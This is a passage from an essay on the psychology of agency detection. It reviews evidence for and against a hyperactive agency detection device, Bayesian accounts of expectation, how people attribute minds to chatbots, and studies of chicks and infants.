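Maij and colleagues also cite two findings that seem to favour HADD. People who listened to frightening music were more likely to mistake an ambiguous picture of a rope for a snake, and people playing a bargaining game were more likely to think their opponent was a human rather than a computer when the outcome was bad for them. The first finding comes closer to what HADD predicts, because a player who gets a stingy offer may reasonably suspect a human, who has a motive to keep the money.

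Other researchers have tried to unsettle people without frightening them, by making them feel less in control. A popular idea was that people who feel this way see patterns and agents to restore order to the world. *Experimental manipulations of personal control do not increase illusory pattern perception* (2018) reports seven experiments on this idea. Two measured agent detection, and the others measured magical thinking and belief in conspiracies and the paranormal. The manipulations had no detectable effect overall, and a Bayesian analysis, which can weigh evidence for the absence of an effect, favoured the conclusion that there was none. The researchers also repeated an earlier meta-analysis and found a relatively small average effect, with strong signs that journals had mostly published successful experiments. Their doubts apply mainly to the usual method, which is to have people recall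 an episode from their own lives.

Experiments on awe have given the idea more support. In five studies, Valdesolo and Graham (2014), in *Awe, Uncertainty, and Agency Detection*, found that awe made people more inclined to believe in supernatural beings and to see human agency in random events. They attribute this to awe making uncertainty harder to tolerate. Maij and colleagues measured their participants' tolerance of uncertainty and found no significant connection with their bias toward reporting a walker. The two results don't directly conflict, because deciding whether somebody produced a random event is a different task from spotting a walker. But awe is an odd trigger for a mechanism that evolved to detect predators. If uncertainty causes the effect, a general wish for explanations may be behind it.

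### Do believers see more agents?

Because Barrett used HADD to help explain belief in gods and spirits, researchers have often looked for the bias in believers. Van Elk reported in 2013 that believers in the paranormal were more likely than sceptics to detect agents that were not there. The philosopher Maarten Boudry, who defends a role for HADD, points out that the same study found no such link with traditional religious belief.

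A believer who reports more walkers may be especially ready to see people, or may just say "yes" more often. To separate these possibilities, van Elk (2015), in *Perceptual Biases in Relation to Paranormal and Conspiracy Beliefs*, asked 55 visitors at two Dutch paranormal fairs to sort 240 blurry pictures into faces and houses. Both answers mean that something is there, so a habit of saying "yes" favours neither. But a bias towards agents should make believers choose "face" more often.

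Believers showed no bias towards seeing faces. As the pictures became noisier, they made about as many mistakes with houses as with faces. Sceptics were biased towards calling faces houses, although the difference between the groups was statistically significant only at the highest level of noise. Van Elk concluded that the earlier result might reflect a general tendency to say "yes". The sample was small, but the design is better than one that asks only whether an agent is present.

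This also weakens Boudry's argument that a tendency to see intentions is more likely to lead people to believe in ghosts than the other way around. Boudry finds it implausible that believing in ghosts would lead people to see intentions in geometric shapes on a screen. But neither has to cause the other, because someone who readily says "yes" when unsure whether a display shows a walker may also readily agree with a doubtful statement about reincarnation.

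Experiments have mostly failed to produce a link between agent detection and religious belief. In *Seeking the supernatural* (2019), Van Leeuwen and van Elk review studies in which researchers showed people a pair of eyes, or had them judge moving shapes, and then measured their religious belief. They knew of none in which belief increased, and in one it tended to fall. In six further studies, van Elk's group made people think of gods, angels or devils, but this did not lead them to falsely detect agents more often. Van Leeuwen and van Elk suspect that many more null results remain unpublished. They also warn that using brief reminders to change people's judgements has a poor record in psychology generally.

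Neither Maij and colleagues nor Szymanek and colleagues found a correlation between supernatural belief and agent detection. But few of their participants were religious, which would have made a correlation hard to find. Maij and colleagues found that people who regard the world as dangerous were more inclined to report agents, as much in calm conditions as under threat. This tendency could be an inherited wariness, but it could just as easily reflect what those people had learned to expect.

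Virtual reality experiments have not settled the question either. Tratner, McDonald and colleagues studied supernatural belief and false detections in an eerie virtual environment in *Fear the unseen* (2020). Szymanek and colleagues cite this among studies showing that such environments can produce false detections, but describe the evidence on belief as mixed. Tratner told PsyPost that the sample should have been larger and more representative, and that the single setting was "spooky, ominous, and filled with ambiguous stimuli" (*VR study shows how easy it is to get people to incorrectly think they're in the presence of another being*, 2020). The experimenters had also told participants to look out for agents.

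Believers may even be worse at spotting real pursuit. In an experiment described in *Chasing the supernatural*, a conference abstract, people steered a disc (the "sheep") around a screen full of identical discs, one of which (the "wolf") was chasing it. To avoid capture, they had to work out which disc was the wolf. Those who reported spiritual or supernatural experiences did this less well, and differences in age, education or general religiousness did not explain the result. The researchers interpret it as a kind of hyperactive agency detection. Someone who sees wolves everywhere would have trouble finding the real one, but so would someone who is bad at recognising a chase, and we cannot tell which is the case from poor performance alone.

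### Faces in clouds and toast

Faces are probably the most familiar example of seeing something that is not there. According to Van Leeuwen and van Elk, people in some experiments reported faces in as many as 30 to 40% of pictures of random noise, though individuals varied greatly. The illusion is also fast and involuntary, as one would expect of an evolved detector.

The mistake is also very brief. Willard and Russell-Wilks cite evidence that people correct it within about 250 milliseconds. People may still see the pattern afterwards, such as a startled face in an electrical socket, but they don't think the socket is startled. They may even give the face an age or a sex, though Willard and Russell-Wilks argue that these details come from learned biases.

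Van Leeuwen and van Elk call such an impression an intuition and distinguish it from a belief. An intuition is fleeting and contains very little information. You might sense that something is nearby, but the idea that it is the mother of Jesus, visiting you in hospital, would have to come from what you already believed. Likewise, a person who briefly feels that a voice assistant is listening with sympathy has not yet formed a belief about what it feels.

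Illusory faces are also weaker evidence for a single agency-detecting device than they first appear. The fusiform face area, a brain region, responds strongly to faces. Damage to it makes faces harder to recognise, and electrically stimulating it can make a real face appear distorted. But the region also responds to cars in car experts and to birds in bird experts, which suggests that it may serve visual expertise more generally. Other regions help people to recognise bodies, voices and the way living things move. Van Leeuwen and van Elk conclude that humans have a collection of abilities for detecting agents, some of which also serve other purposes. They acknowledge that HADD could be kept in a revised form, as a collection of abilities instead of a single device. Each ability might then have its own bias, or none, which would fit Maij and colleagues' different results for human figures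 and for intentions.

### Could rare mistakes be enough?

Willard and Russell-Wilks conclude that HADD has gained "no supportive empirical evidence in almost 30 years". They discuss a reply by Atkinson (2024), who thinks critics have confused explaining how religion began with explaining why people remain religious today. HADD might explain only how it began, and Atkinson argues that many critics rejected the theory after testing only its role in sustaining belief. Boudry similarly argues that although people now learn their religion mostly from parents and teachers, the first believers cannot have learned it from anyone. On his account, the theory requires only that false detections occasionally grew into beliefs which then spread.

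This is a good answer to the failed correlations. If a few people long ago mistook the wind for a spirit and persuaded their neighbours, we have no reason to expect churchgoers in Utrecht to see more walking figures among dots than atheists do. But it does not explain the lean towards "absent", because an account of how religion began also needs people to over-detect agents if it relies on *hyperactive* detection. Willard and Russell-Wilks say much the same. They add that critics understood the distinction, and that researchers turned to the maintenance of belief in the hope of rescuing a theory whose central bias they could not find.

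Their verdict is nonetheless too sweeping. People saw intentions in more than half of the randomly moving shapes, and the empty forest result doesn't rule out an effect of threat. Much of the evidence on both sides comes from van Elk and a few collaborators, who worked mostly with Dutch volunteers, none of whom faced anything like a predator. The experiments give good reason to doubt that people are generally prone to perceive others who are not there, but a narrower bias toward seeing intentions, or a modest one that appears in danger, is still possible.

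If rare mistakes are enough to start a religion, the detector need not be hyperactive, so Boudry's defence may undermine the claim it is meant to support. Even people who lean towards "absent", as participants did in most of Maij and colleagues' experiments, would have many false alarms over a lifetime.

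## How could people learn to infer agents and minds?

A theory of agency detection has to explain why people sometimes perceive someone who is not there, and why they usually lean towards answering "absent" when an experimenter shows them an unclear figure. In *Predictive coding in agency detection*, Andersen (2017) proposed that people perceive absent agents when they expect agents and their senses are unreliable. This predictive processing account involves no special device for detecting agents. People can learn to expect agents from their own experience or from what others tell them.

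### Expectation and unreliable senses

Andersen starts from a general theory of perception, according to which the brain constantly predicts the signals that will arrive from the senses and revises its predictions when they fail. Suppose that a hiker notices something moving beside the path, which could be a person or a branch in the wind. How probable each explanation becomes depends on how probable it was beforehand (the prior) and on how well it would account for what she sees (the likelihood). Bayes' rule combines the two:

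odds of a person after the sight = odds before it × (chance of this sight if it is a person ÷ chance of this sight if it is a branch)

According to Andersen, the hiker consciously sees whichever explanation comes out ahead.

In daylight, a branch looks very different from a person. In fog, both look like a grey smudge, so the likelihoods are nearly equal and the prior decides. Suppose the thing really is a branch. In daylight, what the hiker sees is 20 times likelier to come from a branch than from a person, but in fog it is only 1.25 times likelier. One hiker has heard that an escaped prisoner is nearby, and gives a 60% chance that anything moving is a person. Another hiker gives 5%. After looking, they should give these chances:

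| Chance of a person beforehand | After looking in daylight | After looking in fog |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 7% | 55% |
| 5% | 0.3% | 4% |

Only the first hiker would see a person, and only in fog. The same reasoning applies to things that are not agents. In Andersen's example, someone whose shoe bumps into something in the dark will probably perceive it as a snake if they are in a snake pit and as a stone if they are in a quarry.

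This would explain why people sorting blurry pictures into faces and houses don't generally favour faces. As the noise increases, "face" and "house" fit the picture equally well, and the participants have no reason to expect more faces than houses.

In *Explaining agency detection within a domain-specific, culturally attuned model*, Sasaki and Cohen (2017) object that someone who reasoned in this way and never met a ghost should eventually conclude that there are none. Andersen replies that unreliable senses also make mistakes hard to correct, because the brain gives little weight to a failed prediction when it expects poor input. Someone lying in bed who mistakes a tapping at the window for a burglar can get up and find a branch. But false impressions last when people can't or don't want to investigate. Andersen notes that ghosts supposedly appear at night or in dim places, and that people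 commonly pray and meditate in quiet surroundings with their eyes closed.

Experiments with the "God helmet" illustrate how expectation can lead people to sense a presence. The neuroscientist Michael Persinger claimed that weak magnetic fields from this device made 80% of people sense one. A Swedish team borrowed the equipment and found in a double-blind test that turning the helmet on made no difference. Suggestible participants tended to be the ones reporting unusual experiences. Persinger disputed the team's methods. Andersen and other Danish researchers later told people that a helmet would make them sense a presence, then had them wear it in sensory deprivation. The helmet did nothing, but some of them still sensed a presence, and spiritists did so significantly more often than a control group.

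### Telling people what to expect

Experimenters can test the account's prediction by changing what people expect. Andersen and colleagues did this in 2019 in a virtual environment that contained no agents. Szymanek and colleagues report that participants detected more agents if the experimenters had led them to expect more, or if their view was less reliable. But every detection was a false alarm, as in the empty forest, so the experiment could not measure correct detections.

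Two later experiments included real targets. Szymanek, Homan and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of expectations and sensory unreliability on voice detection*, led participants to expect more or fewer voices than a set of recordings contained. Those who expected many voices were more inclined to report a voice, and those who expected few were more inclined to report none, especially when the recordings were noisy. Willard and Russell-Wilks point out that the participants' errors followed their expectations, with no general tendency to hear too many voices.

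Szymanek, Senderecka and Hohol (2026), in *I see moving people*, used walking figures made of dots, much like those of Maij and colleagues. They told half of their 74 participants that each display had a 75% chance of containing a walker, and told the other half that the chance was 25%. The true chance was 50% for everyone. Each participant judged 160 two-second displays, with between 24 and 192 extra dots to hide any walker. They also showed more walkers during practice to the group told 75%, so the expectation came partly from experience.

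The group expecting more walkers was readier to answer "present". The groups' average response bias, c, differed by about 0.27 with the fewest extra dots and 0.53 with the most. But the extra dots also moved both groups towards answering "absent", which is the opposite of what a detector that defaults to "agent" should do.

The shift towards "absent" is awkward for the predictive processing account as well. Someone who believes that a proportion *p* of the displays contain a walker, and who wants to be right as often as possible, should set her criterion at

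c = ln[(1 − *p*)/*p*] ÷ d′

where d′ is her ability to tell walkers from scrambled dots. For *p* = 75%, the logarithm is −1.1. If d′ is 2, c should be −0.55, and if noise reduces d′ to 0.5, c should be −2.2. So the harder the task becomes, the more she should rely on the figure of 75% and answer "present". For *p* = 25%, the numbers are the same with a plus sign, and the gap between the groups should grow from 1.1 to 4.4.

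The real gap also grew, but it was far smaller, and the group expecting 75% moved the wrong way as the noise increased. Perhaps the participants did not fully believe the figures. Like Maij and colleagues' participants, they may also have reported only walkers they saw, not ones they merely suspected.

It is also unclear whether expectation changed what participants saw or only what they guessed. The experimenters acknowledge that participants may have relied on the stated percentages when the noise was worst. As evidence that participants weren't just trying to please them, they report that the 26 who worked out the purpose of the study early on showed almost no effect. This is reassuring, but people who realized the percentages were false would probably have ignored them when guessing too.

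Other research suggests that words can sometimes affect perception itself. Andersen cites an experiment in which Lupyan and Ward showed a picture to one eye and flashed images to the other, which kept people from consciously seeing the picture. Hearing the name of the hidden object was enough to make it visible.

### From agents to minds

Spotting a walker does not reveal where the walker is going or why. People can usually see what an AI does without difficulty, so when they say that a chatbot wants or understands something, they are interpreting its behaviour, not detecting it. Theories of how they interpret it differ in how much weight they give to evidence.

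Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum proposed in 2009 that people work out goals by inverse planning, which means asking which goal would make the observed actions efficient. Suppose a wheeled robot drives along a wall, rounds the end and turns back towards a charger on the other side. An observer considers whether it is heading for the charger, heading for a parcel elsewhere in the room, or wandering aimlessly.

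| Explanation | Chance beforehand | Chance of this route if true | Chance afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heading for the charger | 30% | 80% | 83% |
| Heading for the parcel | 30% | 10% | 10% |
| Wandering | 40% | 5% | 7% |

Without the wall, the same detour would be a poor way to reach the charger. Suppose a robot heading for the charger would then take that detour only 5% of the time. The chance that the charger is the robot's goal would fall from 83% to 23%, even though its movements had not changed.

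Inverse planning reverses Dennett's intentional stance, in which a chess player predicts the computer's move by assuming that it wants to win. The observer here sees the robot's moves and infers what it wants. This inference gives people a good reason to attribute goals to machines, and it doesn't depend on faces or feelings. It can also be wrong, as it may have been when Maij and colleagues' participants saw intention in randomly moving shapes that never touched.

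Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo's *On Seeing Human* (2007) proposes a three-factor theory of anthropomorphism more generally. Willard and Russell-Wilks summarise the factors as the ease of explaining things in terms of familiar human thoughts and desires, the need to understand something and feel able to influence it, and loneliness. Guthrie had dismissed similar ideas about familiarity and comfort as explanations of religion, but the three-factor theory does not need either one to explain every case. A person might see a mind in a car because it behaves unpredictably and in a pet because she is lonely.

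Only the first factor describes an inference from what people know. The other two are motives. A lonely person has no more evidence than anyone else that her vacuum cleaner likes her. If loneliness makes her readier to think so, it has lowered the amount of evidence she needs without changing her ability to tell whether it's true. The effect of loneliness has some experimental support. Willard and Russell-Wilks cite a study in which reminding people of their social connections could reduce anthropomorphism.

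The need to understand and influence things is different from feeling out of control, though the two may look alike. The idea that people see patterns when they feel out of control has had little success in experiments. Van Elk (2025), in *'God of the Gaps'*, points out that people can lack control over something perfectly predictable, or have control over something that isn't. Asking people to recall a time they felt powerless does not make anything in front of them harder to predict.

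Willard and Russell-Wilks base their own proposal mainly on the first two factors. They argue that people prefer any explanation of an important event to none, and turn to minds when simpler explanations fail. For example, people might explain a sudden storm as the work of something angry. This explanation also gives them something to do, because angry beings can sometimes be appeased. On this view, people attribute minds slowly and deliberately, through a process they practise and elaborate over generations.

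A classic example comes from the anthropologist E. E. Evans-Pritchard, who lived among the Azande of central Africa. When a granary collapsed on some people, the Azande knew that termites had eaten through it. They still blamed witchcraft, because termites did not explain why the granary fell at that moment on those people.

In a reply to Andersen, the psychologists Granqvist and Nkara object that people often give an experience a religious meaning because they did *not* expect it. Andersen answers that his theory is about how false perceptions arise, not how people interpret them afterwards. Willard and Russell-Wilks are mostly concerned with interpretation, so their theory and Andersen's could both be right.

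Willard and Russell-Wilks also predict that people will stop appealing to minds when they accept a mechanical explanation. They cite rainmaking rituals in China, which declined because people adopted a scientific view of rain, not because anyone had shown that the rituals failed.

The proposal is less convincing about why people choose minds as explanations. Willard and Russell-Wilks acknowledge that some cultures explain misfortune by karma, which is a force rather than an agent. So a gap in understanding does not by itself lead people to infer a mind. It is also hard to see how a slow search for explanations could account for the fluent stories people tell about moving triangles, when they could simply describe the shapes and their movements. Working out what a god wants may well take effort, but it is less clear that telling a chatbot not to be upset takes much.

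### What a fluent reply is evidence of

People could have learned from experience to treat fluent language as a sign of a person. This rule was sound while almost all fluent language came from humans, but it later stopped working.

Suppose someone exchanges messages with a stranger who may be a person or a program, and that people write fluently 95% of the time. How strongly a fluent reply suggests that the stranger is a person depends on how often programs write fluently.

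| Programs that reply fluently | Strength of the evidence for a person | Chance of a person, starting from 50% | Chance of a person, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95 to 1 | 99% | 91% |
| 20% | 4.75 to 1 | 83% | 35% |
| 95% | 1 to 1 | 50% | 10% |

When programs rarely wrote well, one fluent reply could convince someone that she was talking to a person, even if she had strongly suspected a program. Once programs are as fluent as people, a fluent reply is no evidence either way, and she should believe whatever she believed before reading it. If she was 50% sure that she was talking to a person, and still assumes that programs write fluently only 1% of the time, the reply will make her 99% sure when she should still be 50% sure. Outdated experience can cause this serious mistake without any evolved bias. She can correct it because she will sometimes find out who wrote the messages.

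"A person wrote this" is a different claim from "this system has a mind". A user who has opened a chatbot already knows that no person is writing the replies, and she may still wonder whether the program understands her. The table does not help her. It compares people with programs, whereas she needs to compare programs that have minds with programs that do not. The relevant ratio is

chance of a fluent reply from a program with a mind ÷ chance of a fluent reply from a program without one

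Counting past cases can't show how often programs without beliefs write fluently, because people don't agree on which programs have beliefs. Suppose two users both start by giving a 20% chance that a chatbot has beliefs, and agree that a program with beliefs would write fluently 95% of the time. One thinks a program without beliefs could do so only 10% of the time, so a fluent reply should raise her estimate to 70%. The other thinks training on enough text would produce fluency 90% of the time without any beliefs, so her estimate should rise only to 21%. They reason equally well from the same reply, but their estimates differ because they disagree about what it takes to produce fluent language.

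Joseph Weizenbaum's 1966 chatbot ELIZA used simple pattern matching, yet users credited it with understanding, which is evidence that programs can seem to understand without doing so. But ELIZA could do very little else, so it is a poor guide to systems that can also carry out long tasks. *LLMorphism* argues that similar language does not show similar thinking. That is true, but it does not follow that the thinking is different.

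The ratio also depends on which mental state is in question. A system that correctly answers new questions about a story gives some evidence that it keeps track of the events, which is at least part of having beliefs about them. A system that writes movingly about grief gives much weaker evidence that it feels grief, because it could have learned to write that way from people who felt it. A phone call might correct a user who is wrong about who wrote a message, but nothing similar corrects her if she is wrong about a machine's feelings. Her opinion may stay close to whatever she first expected, much as Andersen describes for ghosts in the dark.

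### Where do the priors come from?

Andersen argues that the prior expectations that shape perception come mostly from culture. People learn from sermons, scripture and stories where they might meet spirits. Experienced believers can also teach newcomers how to interpret their sensations. For example, evangelical Christians may learn to recognise a tingling feeling as the Holy Spirit, and the expectation grows stronger each time they feel it.

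Guthrie objected that this leaves the first believers unexplained, as does Boudry. Willard raised a related problem in her reply to Andersen. If people imagine absent agents the same way they imagine absent avalanches, the theory doesn't explain why religions everywhere are full of agents. Andersen argues that ideas about agents spread well because they are memorable and useful, particularly if the agents know people's secrets. This may be true, but then the explanation comes from a theory of how ideas spread, not a theory of perception.

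The more basic criticism is that Bayes' rule only compares explanations that someone has already thought of. Countless descriptions fit any object, such as "it weighs more than me" and "it is worth less than $10". Sasaki and Cohen, who make this criticism, ask why people would think of "it is an agent" at all, and suggest that people have specialised mechanisms that bring it to mind.

Andersen replies that priors determine which explanation people choose, and that agents are very easy to learn about because, unlike everything else, they disobey Newton's laws of motion. Agents do not literally disobey these laws. He presumably means that they start and turn without anything visibly pushing them, which is a useful cue. But a prior can only rank explanations that are already available, so his reply does not fully answer the question.

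Priors can also be inherited. Asprem, a historian of religions, argues that some must be, because a creature that wanted only to avoid surprises would otherwise sit in a dark, quiet cave until it died. Inherited priors make a new version of HADD possible. The second hiker, who had learned to expect a person only 5% of the time, gave a 4% chance of one in the fog. If she had also inherited a tendency to multiply the odds of an agent by 30, she would give 56% and see a person, just like the hiker who had heard about the prisoner. Granqvist and Nkara point out that a Bayesian could even describe a rigid agency-detecting module as an inherited prior too strong for experience to change.

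So the mathematics is compatible with both evolved and learned priors. Andersen accepts that evolved priors for agents are possible, but says that nobody has shown that people have them. He adds that people mistake boulders for bears, but also miss real animals, mistaking "lizards for leaves, and cats for cushions". If people had inherited a prior as strong as the hiker's, they should also have answered "present" more often as the dots or pictures became noisier, but they did not. Maij and van Elk reply that people in these tasks had to decide deliberately what they had consciously seen. They suggest measuring sweating or avoidance, which might reveal a bias that never becomes a belief. Andersen answers that HADD's defenders had set out to explain conscious experiences of agents.

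Another problem is that theorists can choose priors that make the account fit almost any result. Van Elk makes this criticism of a different Bayesian theory, in which people infer gods as hidden causes of events they cannot otherwise explain. If a prophecy fails, its defenders can say that believers got the date wrong or that another god intervened. He thinks such theories must specify in advance when people will *not* appeal to the supernatural.

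The same criticism applies to Andersen's account whenever someone infers the priors from the result. For example, a defender could say that answers shift towards "absent" in noisy displays because people have learned not to expect to see figures among the dots. This may well be correct, but a defender could equally have explained a shift in the other direction. The experiments on expectation are valuable because the researchers set the expectations themselves and predicted which way the answers would shift.

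We can test whether a prior is fixed by seeing whether experience can override it. People and chickens both assume that light comes from above when they judge shapes from shading. Andersen reports that chickens kept in cages lit from below never adjusted, whereas people soon learn to adjust.

He also proposed a test of whether agents are special. Experimenters would send people into an empty virtual landscape and tell some to look for agents and others to look for tumbleweed. If noise and expectation led people to mistakenly see tumbleweed as readily as agents, there would be little need to propose a mechanism devoted to agents. None of the experiments on beings, voices and walkers included such a comparison. Even if people saw agents more readily, either an evolved bias or learning could explain the result, because adults have spent their lives among people and very little time among tumbleweed.

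## Which parts of agency perception are present early in life?

Adults have spent their lives among people, so researchers looking for an inherited component test babies and young animals, which have had little time to learn. Newly hatched chicks are especially useful because experimenters can keep them in darkness until the test.

### Chicks and newborn babies

Vallortigara, Regolin and Marconato (2005), in *Visually Inexperienced Chicks Exhibit Spontaneous Preference for Biological Motion Patterns*, tested 765 chicks hatched in total darkness. They put each chick in a runway with a screen at either end and recorded for six minutes which end it stayed near. Each screen showed 13 moving dots. In one display, the dots followed the joints of a walking hen. In others, the dots formed a rigid, rotating hen shape or moved at random. In a "scrambled hen", each dot moved as it did in the walking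 hen but started from a different position.

The chicks preferred the walking hen to the rotating shape and the random dots, but they liked the scrambled hen and a walking cat just as much. The hen, scrambled hen and cat displays all show what the experimenters call semi-rigid motion, in which some dots, such as two on the same limb, stay a fixed distance apart while their distance from other dots changes. Vertebrates move like this, and the experimenters think the preference helps a chick find something to imprint on, which in nature is usually its mother.

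This is good evidence of an inherited preference, but it fits badly with the idea that agency detection evolved to protect animals from predators, because the preference can lead a chick to walk towards a cat. The preference may also need some activity to develop. Before the test, the experimenters made the chicks walk on a slow treadmill in the dark for half an hour, because earlier work had found this exercise crucial. Chicks also do not prefer every cue that might indicate an agent. Rosa-Salva, Hernik and colleagues (2023) found that they did not prefer objects with a stable body orientation.

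Human babies show a similar preference. Simion, Regolin and Bulf (2008), in *A predisposition for biological motion in the newborn baby*, found that two-day-olds looked longer at biological motion than at other motion, and longer at upright displays than at upside-down ones. The 18 babies spent about two thirds of their looking time on the biological display, according to National Geographic's *Newborn babies have a preference for the way living things move*. The moving dots in that display came from a walking hen, so the babies could not have learned the pattern by watching people for two days. However, *Anomalous Perception of Biological Motion in Autism*, a review, notes that the experiment could not rule out an effect of experience in the womb.

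The preference for biological motion is crude and not always present. *Three Months-Old' Preferences for Biological Motion Configuration and Its Subsequent Decline* reports that newborns, like chicks, do not prefer a coherent walker to a scrambled one. It also describes a 1982 study in which two-month-olds had no preference between a walker and moving dots. This may be because an early reflex fades before more deliberate attention replaces it. Lunghi and Di Giorgio (2024), in *I like the way you move*, describe such a change at around two to three months, but acknowledge that its basis in the newborn brain is largely speculative.

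Another experiment had the opposite result. Méary, Kitromilides and colleagues (2007) showed four-day-olds single moving dots, and the babies looked longer at the non-biological motion. The researchers suggest that it surprised them, which would mean that they already expected biological motion. This is possible, but if longer looking can be read as either attraction to biological motion or surprise at non-biological motion, either result supports an inborn sensitivity. Testing the idea would require predicting in advance which motion babies will look at longer.

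Researchers have also tested simpler cues. In *Newborns' sensitivity to speed changes as a building block for animacy perception* (Di Giorgio, Lunghi and colleagues, 2021), 48 babies with an average age of less than two days saw one object move at a constant speed and another change speed without being touched.

| Change of speed | Babies | Share of looking time spent on the changing object |
|---|---|---|
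| Speeds up | 12 | 47.8% |
| Slows down | 11 | 49.4% |
| Speeds up, then slows down | 13 | 55.1% |
| Slows down, then speeds up | 12 | 49.3% |

Only the 55.1% differed significantly from an even split (*p* = .033). This is weak evidence on its own, because four such tests would produce at least one significant result about 19% of the time even if babies had no preferences. The result is more believable because the same sequence attracts chicks and makes objects look alive to adults. The same research group had previously found that newborns preferred an object that started moving by itself to one that was already moving when it appeared.

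### Attention to agents without a bias

A chick that approaches dots on a screen is responding to a real cue if the dots were traced from a film of a hen, as they were in this experiment. Heider and Simmel's viewers were responding to real cues in much the same way. The chick is still in a sense mistaken, because no hen is there. The experiment also cannot measure response bias, because a chick or a baby has no way to answer that neither display contains an animal. Its choice shows that it can tell the displays apart and prefers one.

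The scrambled hen attracted chicks as much as the real one did, which defenders of HADD could cite as support. But the chicks did not treat every unclear pattern as an animal, since they avoided the random dots, which moved at the same average speed. Human adults are more discriminating. In Maij and colleagues' experiments, the trials without an agent showed scrambled walkers, and adults leaned towards answering "absent". The comparison is loose, because looking at a display is different from answering a question about it, but it suggests that people demand more evidence of an agent as they grow up.

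Adults pay special attention to living things. Lunghi and Di Giorgio review experiments in which people detected animate things more quickly and accurately than inanimate ones, for example when looking for a change in a picture. According to the animate-monitoring hypothesis, human attention evolved to prioritize living things, though some researchers have questioned this. Even if the hypothesis is right, it does not support HADD, because detecting animals more accurately reflects greater sensitivity, not response bias.

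Eleven-month-olds notice changes to animate things faster than changes to inanimate ones. But people have fed and entertained them for nearly a year by that age, so they may have learned to do this. Even Willard and Russell-Wilks, who reject the idea of a hyperactive agency detection device (HADD), accept that infants can detect agents.

### Balls that jump over walls

Infants also seem to expect agents to pursue goals efficiently. Csibra (2003), in *Teleological and referential understanding of action in infancy*, describes experiments in which he, György Gergely and others showed infants a ball jumping over an obstacle to reach another ball. Once the infants had lost interest, the experimenters removed the obstacle. The ball then either made the same jump or went straight to the other ball. The jump was the more familiar movement, but infants of nine and twelve months looked longer at it,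 as if they had expected the ball to take the shorter route. Other infants, who had first seen the ball make the same jump with the obstacle out of its way, did not show this pattern.

This resembles the reasoning about the robot that drove around a wall to reach its charger. Twelve-month-olds can also infer an obstacle from the movement. When a ball jumped behind a screen, they looked longer if removing the screen revealed nothing to jump over.

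Six-month-olds seem to expect agents to move efficiently even when no straight path is available. In Liu and Spelke's *Six-month-old infants expect agents to minimize the cost of their actions* (2017), twenty infants watched a ball jump over tall barriers and then over a very low one. They looked for 16.2 seconds on average when it jumped needlessly high over the low barrier and 11.4 seconds when it jumped just high enough. Both paths were curved, so an expectation that things move in straight lines would not explain the difference. In another experiment, infants expected efficient jumps even from a ball that had previously jumped with nothing in its way.

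Before infants can reach for things themselves, they expect others to reach directly when nothing is in the way. In *Origins of the concepts cause, cost, and goal in prereaching infants* (Liu, Brooks and Spelke, 2019), three-month-olds watched a hand reach over a barrier and touch a ball, which lit up. After the barrier disappeared, they looked at the old curved reach for 15.4 seconds and at a direct one for 12.4 seconds. Infants who had seen the same curved reach without a barrier in the way looked slightly longer at the direct one. The effect was absent when the ball lit up half a second late and without being touched, and the results were weak when the hand picked the ball up.

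These infants could not have learned about efficient reaching from their own successes, but they may have learned from watching adults for three months. *Teleological Reasoning in 4-Month-Old Infants* found a similar sensitivity to irrational actions and leaves open whether it is innate or comes from early experience. Learning does supply some of the details. *Infants rationally infer the goals of other people's reaches* (Woo, 2023) reports that three-month-olds treat reaching as directed at a goal, but quickly learn from watching a particular person whether her goal is an object or a place.

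All these experiments depend on looking times, which critics consider too noisy to reveal what infants think. *Perceptual and conceptual novelty independently guide infant looking behaviour* (Kunin, Piccolo and colleagues, 2024) combined 76 studies with 1,899 infants aged 3 to 12 months. Infants looked about 25% longer at unexpected events than at expected ones. The average effect was 0.29 standard deviations, or between 0.17 and 0.23 after two corrections for unpublished studies that found no effect. So the effect is probably real but small.

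Kunin and colleagues found no evidence that the effect was larger for events involving agents than for events involving ordinary objects, such as a ball hovering in mid-air. Infants seem to have expectations about how agents behave, much as they have expectations about how objects fall. A bias towards seeing agents would go beyond having such expectations.

The infants in these studies were probably mostly White and from North America or Western Europe, so the studies cannot show how much agency perception depends on culture. German and Amazonian Indian adults both judged intentions accurately, but this is only weak evidence that the ability doesn't depend on culture, because both groups had many years to learn how people move.

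The claim that infants judge character has weaker support. In the best-known experiment, infants watch one figure help another up a hill and a third push it down, then choose between the helper and the hinderer. *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* (2025) reports that when many laboratories repeated the experiment, 49.34% of infants chose the helper, which is no different from chance.

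### From goals to minds

An infant can expect a ball to take the shortest route without thinking that the ball has a mind. Csibra points out that the goal and the wall are enough to predict what the ball will do, without supposing that it *wants* to reach its companion or *believes* that the wall is solid. He and Gergely call this way of interpreting behaviour the teleological stance, and distinguish it from Dennett's intentional stance, which adds beliefs and desires. *Teleological reasoning in infancy* (2003) proposes that children later apply the same principle of efficiency to beliefs and desires.

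Csibra cites studies of autistic people as evidence that attributing goals and working out what others are thinking are separate abilities. Autism often makes the second difficult, but the autistic people in these studies attributed goals to animated shapes just as typical children did. The programmer made four judgements about the coding assistant, and the one about its goal may therefore draw on an ability that appears in the first year of life.

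Infants can attribute a goal to a faceless object if it moves efficiently, even when it doesn't move by itself. Self-propelled movement makes them more likely to do so. Infants also notice when an object reacts to them. Csibra reports that twelve-month-olds will follow the "gaze" of a non-human object if it reacts to their sounds and movements. Ten-month-olds have treated an obviously mechanical robot as a partner in communication for the same reason. Beier and Carey (2013) describe a proposal that infants are especially sensitive to responses that follow the turn-taking pattern of communication and are reliable but not perfectly predictable.

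Chatbots have no bodies, but they take turns, and their replies depend on what the user says without simply repeating it. If an early disposition affects how people react to chatbots, it is more likely a sensitivity to this kind of exchange than to the way animals walk. That sensitivity would explain why people easily treat a chatbot as someone to talk to, but not why they think it has feelings, since, according to Csibra, infants follow a robot's gaze without understanding anything about its mental states.

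Children interpret behaviour in richer ways as they get older. *A Longitudinal Investigation of Preferential Attention to Biological Motion* reports that 12-month-olds, but not 9-month-olds, respond when a figure made of dots directs their attention to something. In studies Csibra cites, 18-month-olds who watched an adult fail at a task copied what the adult had been trying to do, while 12-month-olds did not. By age five, according to Liu and Spelke, children attribute beliefs and desires by assuming that people plan their actions sensibly. These ages alone do not show that children learn these abilities, since their brains are also maturing.

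### A combined position

Di Giorgio and colleagues describe three theories of how infants come to distinguish living things from objects. In the first, infants are born with specialised systems for identifying agents. In the second, they learn the difference by the same general methods they use to learn everything else. In the third, called cue-based bootstrapping, they are born attending to a few simple motion cues, which give them a head start in learning what living things are like.

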